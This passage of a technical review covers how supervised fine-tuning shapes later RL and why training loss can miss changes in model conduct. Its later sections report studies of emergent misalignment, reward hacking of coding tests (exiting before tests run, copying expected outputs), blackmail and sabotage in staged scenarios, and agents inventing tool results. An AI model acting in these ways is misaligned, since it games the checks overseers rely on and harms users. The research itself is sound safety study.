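| Third from last | not needed | not needed | not needed | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Second from last | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Last | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The student is only a sixth as likely as the teacher to write what follows the third token from the end, so that token gets a weight of about a sixth. Over hundreds of tokens, the product of such ratios would become extremely large or small, so Zhang and colleagues keep each ratio between 0.92 and 1.35, which gives the milder weights in the last column. A single unlikely token then lowers the earlier weights by at most 8%, but 50 of them lower the weights by a factor of 55. Because of the discount, the first token of a 1,000-token solution would have a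 weight of only 0.37 even if student and teacher agreed completely.

Zhang and colleagues compared PEAR with other SFT objectives on logic puzzles. The students, Qwen3 base models, learned from about 100,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-8B and then went through identical GRPO training. One objective adds a KL penalty that keeps the student close to the original model. Others train only on tokens whose probability p is above or below a threshold, with either the ordinary loss or 1 − p. TALR gives likely tokens larger weights, and the power loss is (1 − p^α)/α. The table shows the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt:

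| SFT objective | 1.7B, before RL | 1.7B, after RL | 4B, before RL | 4B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | 20.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 63.8% |
| SFT with a weak KL penalty | 10.0% | 42.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Ordinary SFT | 22.5% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 42.5% |
| Power loss | 8.8% | 21.3% | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Likely tokens, loss 1 − p | 13.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Unlikely tokens, loss 1 − p | 3.8% | 16.3% | 32.5% | 38.8% |
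| TALR | 8.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 36.4% |
| Likely tokens, ordinary loss | 20.0% | 10.0% | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| Unlikely tokens, ordinary loss | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26.3% |

Two of the 1.7B models each solved 20% of the puzzles before RL. After RL, the one trained with PEAR solved 45%, and the one trained with the ordinary loss on only the likely tokens solved 10%. The 4B model with the best score before RL had the same score after RL as the ordinary SFT model, which had started 27.5 points behind.

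The ranking after RL also changed with model size. Training on likely tokens with the ordinary loss tied for last at 1.7B and came second at 4B. Some of this is probably chance. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of only 80 puzzles, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of seven or eight points. PEAR's leads of 15 and 21 points over ordinary SFT are probably real, but its lead over the much simpler KL penalty could easily be chance. The published table also has a second PEAR row for the 1.7B model, with 32.5% before RL and 22.5% after. Its scores before RL exactly match those of the 4B PEAR model, so the row may be a copying error.

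PEAR also did better on mathematics. After RL, its lead over ordinary SFT averaged four to six points for three models and 25 for a fourth, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. Ordinary SFT seems to have damaged that model, which then solved only 1% of AIME problems even after RL. Weighting each token by its own ratio alone did worse than ordinary SFT at three of four model sizes, which supports the idea that the continuation matters. But giving all tokens of a solution the same weight, the product of its ratios, gave a score of 57.5% on the puzzles, compared with 45% for the token weights. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to entire solutions that the student is unlikely to write.

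One result conflicts with those of Kang and colleagues. Among the 1.7B models with a published pass@128, the ordinary SFT model and the two PEAR models had the three lowest pass@128 values but the three best scores after RL. However, the ordinary SFT model's pass@128 is 20%, below its pass@8 of 27.5%. More attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success, so the two figures must come from different test conditions or contain a lot of noise.

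### Coverage and the average loss

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues developed a theory of why a model's loss and its success over many attempts can come apart. Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the training data's distribution, and π̂(y|x) the model's probability. For a number of attempts N, they define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = share of responses, drawn from π, for which π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

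Despite the name, it counts failures, so lower is better. A response counts as uncovered if its probability under the model is at most 1/N of its probability in the data.

The KL divergence, which is the part of cross-entropy that a model can reduce, is the *average* of the logarithm of the same ratio. The coverage profile instead records how often that logarithm exceeds ln N. Two models can have the same average and very different shares above the threshold. Suppose every prompt has exactly one correct response, which the data always give:

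| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct response | 1% for every prompt | 50% for four fifths of prompts, 1 in 625 million for the rest |
| Average cross-entropy per response | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Uncovered at N = 16 | 100% | 20% |
| Uncovered at N = 1,000 | 0% | 20% |
| Solved in 1 attempt | 1% | 40% |
| Solved in 16 attempts | 15% | 80% |
| Solved in 1,000 attempts | over 99.9% | 80% |

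A developer choosing by score after SFT would pick D. That would be the right choice for a short RL run, since 80% of D's groups of 16 responses would contain a success. But D would almost never produce a correct response to the other 20% of prompts. C would produce one for any given prompt after about seven groups on average, so it could overtake D in a long enough run. Which model has better coverage depends on how many attempts the developer can make.

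Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a checker keeps the best. The theory is less complete for RL. They cite evidence that current methods can fail without coverage, but say that nobody knows the minimum RL requires.

### Long responses

The cross-entropy of a whole response is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so it can grow with length even if coverage stays the same. Suppose a model has learned 99% of prompts perfectly but has an extra loss of 0.5 per token on the other 1%. With responses of 100 tokens, the extra loss on those prompts is 50, and the average over all prompts is 0.5. With 1,000 tokens, the average is 5. At N = 1,000, a response is uncovered if its extra loss is at least ln 1,000, or 6.9, so 1% of responses are uncovered at both lengths.

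A training curve would show neither the growth nor the problem, because the average extra loss per token is 0.005 in both cases.

There is a general link between the two quantities:

Cov_N ≤ KL divergence / ln(N/e)

In this example it guarantees only that the uncovered share is at most 8.5% for short responses and 85% for long ones. The guarantee is correct but far too pessimistic, because it allows for the worst possible distribution of errors. Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern in models they trained to find paths in graphs. By the end of training, KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage did not change with length.

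Coverage can still worsen as responses get longer if small errors affect every response. An extra loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over 100 tokens and 10 over 1,000. At N = 1,000, the uncovered share would rise from 0% at 100 tokens to 100% at 1,000 tokens.

### Why next-token training improves coverage

The main theorem sets an upper limit on the uncovered share of the model that best fits n training examples, out of all the models a given design can represent. The limit has two terms, which both shrink as n grows and don't depend explicitly on response length. The first depends on how many models the design can represent when even slight differences count. It is proportional to 1/ln N, so it also shrinks as N grows. The second depends on a similar count that ignores all but very large differences, of about ln N.

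The proof uses the fact that logarithmic loss is high on responses the model leaves uncovered. Suppose a model leaves 1% of responses uncovered at N = 1,000. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 100 would be uncovered, and the model's loss on each would be at least 6.9 higher than the true distribution's. To match the true distribution's total loss, the model's loss on the other examples would have to be about 690 lower. With enough data, a model can't fit the examples that much better than the true distribution does, so this model would not have the best fit.

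The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds the best fit, but real training may not find it. Chen and colleagues proved that, with plain stochastic gradient descent on a simple class of models, coverage can worsen in proportion to response length. Rescaling each gradient to a standard size removes this dependence on length. They speculate that Adam, which does something similar for each parameter, may have the same advantage.

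### Choosing a checkpoint

In the graph experiments, the KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore not always the best one for repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues propose choosing by a tournament instead:

1. Compute each checkpoint's probability for every response in a set of examples.
2. For each pair of checkpoints, count the share of responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability.
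3. Score each checkpoint by its worst result against any rival, and keep the one with the lowest score.

The tournament correctly ranks models C and D at both budgets, whereas held-out loss could not distinguish them. At N = 16, D wins because it gives 50 times as much probability as C to 80% of responses, though C gives far more than D to the other 20%. At N = 1,000, a factor of 50 no longer counts. C then scores 0% and D scores 20%, and the lower score wins.

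The tournament takes little compute because it uses the same probabilities as held-out loss and needs no new samples. In the graph task, the checkpoints selected by the tournament were better for repeated sampling than those selected by KL divergence. The published test did not include an RL run from the selected checkpoints.

In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 3,542 worked solutions, about half from signal processing and the rest from general mathematics. Held-out loss fell from 1.01 to about 0.684, then rose to about 0.71, while training loss kept falling to 0.36. Starting reinforcement learning (RL) from the final checkpoint gave noticeably worse accuracy than starting from an earlier one. Sun suspects that the final model had become too concentrated on the style of its training answers to explore during RL. The rise in held-out loss would have been a useful warning,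 as in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. Sun doesn't give the size of the accuracy gap or the step of the better checkpoint, so the case is only an illustration.

In Sun's other results, RL erased most or all of the lead from SFT. The original model solved 12.4% of the test problems and the fine-tuned model solved 28.8%. After GRPO, the model with SFT scored 34.4% and the one without it scored 34.5%. With two other RL methods, the models that had gone through SFT kept a lead of three to four and a half points. The original model's 12.4% success rate was evidently high enough for RL to work without SFT.

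The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites two more studies in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL. It also cites evidence that SFT helps RL mainly when the original model is weak and can do harm when the model is strong. Kang and colleagues' Qwen3 results would fit that pattern.

The model that scores best after SFT sometimes still scores best after RL. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a method that limits how far SFT changes the model's internal structure usually scored highest both before and after RL, across three models. Methods that scored lower after SFT often gained more from RL but rarely caught up. A high score after SFT is a problem only when the model has lost other good solutions during SFT.

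### What coverage leaves open

Coverage can explain why training on repeated examples and short solutions raises a model's score but limits its later gains, if that training concentrates the model's probability on a few ways of answering. It also fits a result in *PriFT* (2026), where Dynamic Fine-Tuning produced a better model than ordinary SFT, but that model gained less from RL, particularly in pass@16. Coverage is less useful for predicting whether RL will teach a model to combine skills in new ways. Qu cites experiments in which RL taught models to combine two functions that they had only practised separately.

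The coverage profile is impossible to measure on real text because it depends on the true probabilities of the responses. The tournament avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints only with each other, so it can't show whether the winner is good enough for RL. Coverage of whole responses can also be too strict a test, since a model may reach the right answer through reasoning that never appears in the data.

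Pass@k directly measures whether a model can produce a correct answer, but it requires a lot of sampling. If a model fails a question 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, about one in six groups of 16 samples would contain a success that the model could learn from during RL. Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability by counting lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99%. Qu therefore recommends reading a sample of the successful answers to check that the reasoning is valid.

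Each attempt by an agent is a full rollout, so measuring pass@64 on the 89 tasks that Yang and colleagues gave their terminal agents would take at least 5,696 rollouts per agent, instead of 267.

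## Models with similar training curves and different conduct

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves outside its training task. A model trained on code, for example, may start giving dangerous answers to questions about other subjects. Training curves aren't meant to measure such changes, and the loss on a set of coding examples depends only on those examples. But developers often watch little else during training, so it matters whether two runs can have similar curves and still produce models that behave differently. Few studies show both the curves and the models' conduct. In one that does, models with similar losses also behaved similarly.

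### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws that the answers did not mention. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model had evidently learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

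Other narrow data have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. On prompts outside these subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. Even good examples can cause misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, so checking the examples one by one would not have revealed the problem. But the models carried the behaviour over to contexts where it was inappropriate, and the share of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

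The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. When one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone it had trusted, the copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a murder. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, the security-course version of the data did not reduce misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases with that version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% with the original.

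Most of these studies use another language model to judge the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misconduct can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It also points out that a single rate does not show what kind of misconduct a model has learned, and measures eight kinds separately.

A loss can also reveal the change, if someone computes it on the right text. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* includes a test that pairs a misaligned answer with an aligned answer to the same question and measures how fine-tuning changes their relative probabilities. Each of the three models had shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of ten validation pairs. The answers all came from the medical model, so the test may partly measure a shared style. It also requires someone to guess in advance what misconduct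 to look for.

### Misconduct and loss during fine-tuning

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether models with similar losses on narrow data can differ in their wider conduct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using some learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly and others that repeatedly raised and lowered it. The loss curves from the smooth schedules differed early on but eventually converged, while those from the cyclic schedules were very similar whenever the learning rate was the same.

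A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Zhang and colleagues then looked for exceptions, pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned. A large exception might mean that the better-aligned run had fit the same data in a less harmful way.

| Questions | Number | Correlation between loss and alignment | Largest exception, in points |
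|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions on emergent misalignment | 24 | 0.83 | 16.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 0.42 | 9.9 |
| General user questions | 200 | 0.51 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 0.44 | 14.4 |
| Questions about harm | 320 | 0.84 | 1.5 |

The exceptions shrank as the number of questions grew, so they were probably mostly noise. With enough questions, the runs that had learned the harmful data best were also the most misaligned. Training loss was therefore a useful guide to conduct for one model and one data set. The experiment varied only the schedule and the learning rate, so it does not show that loss would still predict conduct with different data or prompts.

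In most of the other combinations of model and data, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the loss, so it rose about as much when the loss fell from 0.2 to 0.1 as when it fell from 2 to 1. An ordinary training curve would look almost flat during the smaller fall, even though the model's conduct was still changing.

Schreiber and Goldstein saw misconduct appear late. They saved a checkpoint every few steps and measured how much of the skill of writing insecure code the model had learned. This is a measure of task performance, not loss. The table covers the seven runs on code that ended in misalignment:

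| Run | Share of the task learned at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment | Step of that checkpoint, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75.1% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.2% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93.3% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 96.6% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 98.5% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% | 8 |

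With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had less than 7% of the task left to learn after step 8. By the end of training, it scored three points lower on a ten-point alignment scale than the copy trained on secure code. A developer who watched only the task score would have seen almost no change. Testing alignment at each checkpoint revealed the change, and stopping early would have avoided most of it. However, "no significant misalignment" may sometimes mean only that the test was too small to detect it. The two seeds of Qwen3-235B also had very different safe stopping points.

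How well early stopping prevents misalignment also depends on the subject of the training data. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance without the misalignment. Medical advice and the alignment test both concern people's safety, so learning the task was nearly the same as failing the test.

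Small details of the data can matter as much as its subject. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the main reason was a difference in response length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Narrow and general solutions

A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money or become harmful in general. Both solutions fit the training examples. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Anna Soligo and colleagues, which found that training reaches the general solution much more easily, as measured by efficiency and stability. Emergent misalignment would then be a case of implicit bias. The two solutions need not have the same loss, since the easier one may also fit the data better after the same amount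 of training. When Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions, they were in effect looking for a narrower solution, and changing the schedule did not produce one.

Nadaf tried to block the general solution. He ran the same responses through a model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the responses were identical, the difference in the model's internal signals reflected only the kind of speaker. He then removed this difference from the signals throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. When he added the difference to a model that had not been fine-tuned, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

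These results support the idea that narrow training changes a general representation of what kind of character is speaking. But the treated model did not learn the narrow behaviour either, so it was not an example of the narrow solution. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a different constraint on internal features that prevented broad misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned when training continued.

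### Reward hacking with a changed prompt

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a program scores the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks during RL also misbehaved elsewhere. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which meant adding a sentence to the training prompt that described hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but mostly without the wider misconduct.

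Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs. Their added prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They measured misconduct by averaging ten scores, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from staged scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Over five runs per condition, models trained with the added prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack, while models that learned to hack without the prompt scored higher.

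In another comparison, they trained some models before RL on 56,000 invented documents, such as magazine articles, that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. These models and those not trained on the documents both ended up hacking in nearly 100% of attempts. But final misconduct scores across runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for the models trained on the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

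Some of this gap existed before RL, mainly in the blackmail scenario. With that scenario excluded, RL raised the score by 0.134 in the models trained on the documents (from 0.298 to 0.432) and by 0.033 in the ordinary ones (from 0.265 to 0.298), although both groups ended with the same hacking rate. The documents made models learn to hack sooner, so the curves were not identical. Jose and Stastny argue that learning sooner did not give these models more training in hacking, because GRPO provides almost no learning signal once every attempt in a group succeeds.

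The documents were meant to prevent misconduct, and questionnaires suggested they had worked. The models described reward hacking favourably and kept this view when challenged. The failure appeared only in tests of behaviour after RL.

Inoculation prompting has not worked everywhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo-7B, an open model, with six different prompts. The model learned to hack with all six and the final results were similar, but the training curves differed because it learned soonest when the prompt asked for hacking and latest when the prompt forbade it. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct in the blackmail and colleague scenarios, the opposite of what one would expect. This is weak evidence against the method, since there was only one run per prompt and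 misconduct was inconsistent throughout the study, but it does show that the Anthropic result may depend on the model or the training set-up.

Golechha and colleagues also describe two Olmo-7B runs that differed only in the strength of a KL penalty and had similar hacking rates throughout training. With the stronger penalty, the model much more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then submitted a hack. A second model detected this by comparing the written reasoning with the submitted code. Because there was only one run for each penalty, the researchers do not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

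The hacking rate in training can also exaggerate how much a model will hack in use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt while the prompt contained an added sentence. When the researchers removed the sentence for testing, the hacking almost disappeared, so the training curve had reflected the prompt as well as the model.

### Agents that depend on action names

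An agent can do well on a benchmark because it understands its tools, or because it has memorised what to type. To separate the two, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions available to an agent. They used synonyms in one test and meaningless symbols in another, and kept a full description of what each action did. The tasks themselves stayed the same. These are the scores on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The AgentLM models had learned from trajectories that used the original names:

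| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

On the original test, the AgentLM models did better than the two OpenAI models. When synonyms replaced the original names, the AgentLM models could hardly do the task. Gu and colleagues found that such agents often kept trying to use the old names, much as Caccia and colleagues' web agent kept clicking on an element from its instructions. Replacing the names with symbols is a less fair test, since GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, also failed it.

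WebShop was an extreme case. On database tasks, AgentLM-14B scored about 38 with any of the names. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning shows its effect more clearly. On household tasks in a text game, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51 with the original names but lowered it from 47 to 36.5 with synonyms, so a developer who tested only the original names would have seen only the improvement.

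Gu and colleagues compared task scores, not losses, so their results do not show that agents with equal training curves depend on names to different degrees. Held-out trajectories with the original names also could not reveal this dependence, for the same reason that Cowling's held-out demonstrations could not reveal a motionless arm.

### Better trajectories, worse steps

In RL, developers usually watch the reward curve for whole attempts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also tracked the quality of single steps. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming tasks in which the agent could revise its code over several turns. During training, the average reward for a whole attempt rose by 0.331, while the average quality of a step, measured by the share of tests its code passed, fell by 0.097.

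The trained and original models may have faced different situations, so Zhu and colleagues also had both act from identical situations, sampling 16 actions from each. The trained model did better than the original in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole. These figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% after the researchers inserted a mistake, so RL had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors.

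This can raise the reward. Suppose the original model writes a correct program on its first turn 40% of the time and repairs a faulty one 10% of the time on each later turn. The trained model succeeds on its first turn 35% of the time but repairs a faulty program 25% of the time on each later turn. With four turns, the original model succeeds in 56% of attempts and the trained one in 73%. With one turn, the original model is better. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the advantage of the trained agents likewise shrank or even reversed when they had few turns.

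The fall in step quality on the programming tasks may not be a fault, because a quick draft that fails some tests can be a sensible way to find out what is wrong. The FrozenLake result is harder to justify, because the researchers could calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. Worse steps matter most when an agent cannot undo them, such as making a payment or deleting a database. Varying the number of turns allowed during training reduced the decline in step quality and improved performance across different turn limits.

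### Agents that invent tool results

In the last case, the loss falls because the agent is learning the wrong text. Standard SFT masks tool output, but Verma warns that if the mask is faulty, the agent learns to write this output itself. It may then invent a price or an order confirmation page instead of calling a tool and waiting for the result. The loss still falls smoothly, since web pages and search results are also predictable text.

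Tool output, such as web pages, can make up most of a trajectory. If it is 90% of the tokens and none of it is masked, the average loss mainly measures how well the model predicts that output, so a lower loss would not mean a better agent.

Verma offers this as a practical lesson, not as the result of a controlled experiment. Predicting tool output is not necessarily harmful, since *Don't Mask the Environment* describes doing it deliberately. The program that runs the agent can also prevent invented results by stopping the model's output at the end of each tool call.

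The mask can also cover too many tokens. Verma describes a missing marker in Qwen3.5's standard conversation format that can cause a common training program to mask every token, so the model learns nothing. A developer can easily find both errors before training by printing one trajectory with the mask shown and checking that only the agent's own words count towards the loss. During training, the developer can let the agent generate freely to see whether it calls its tools or makes up their answers.
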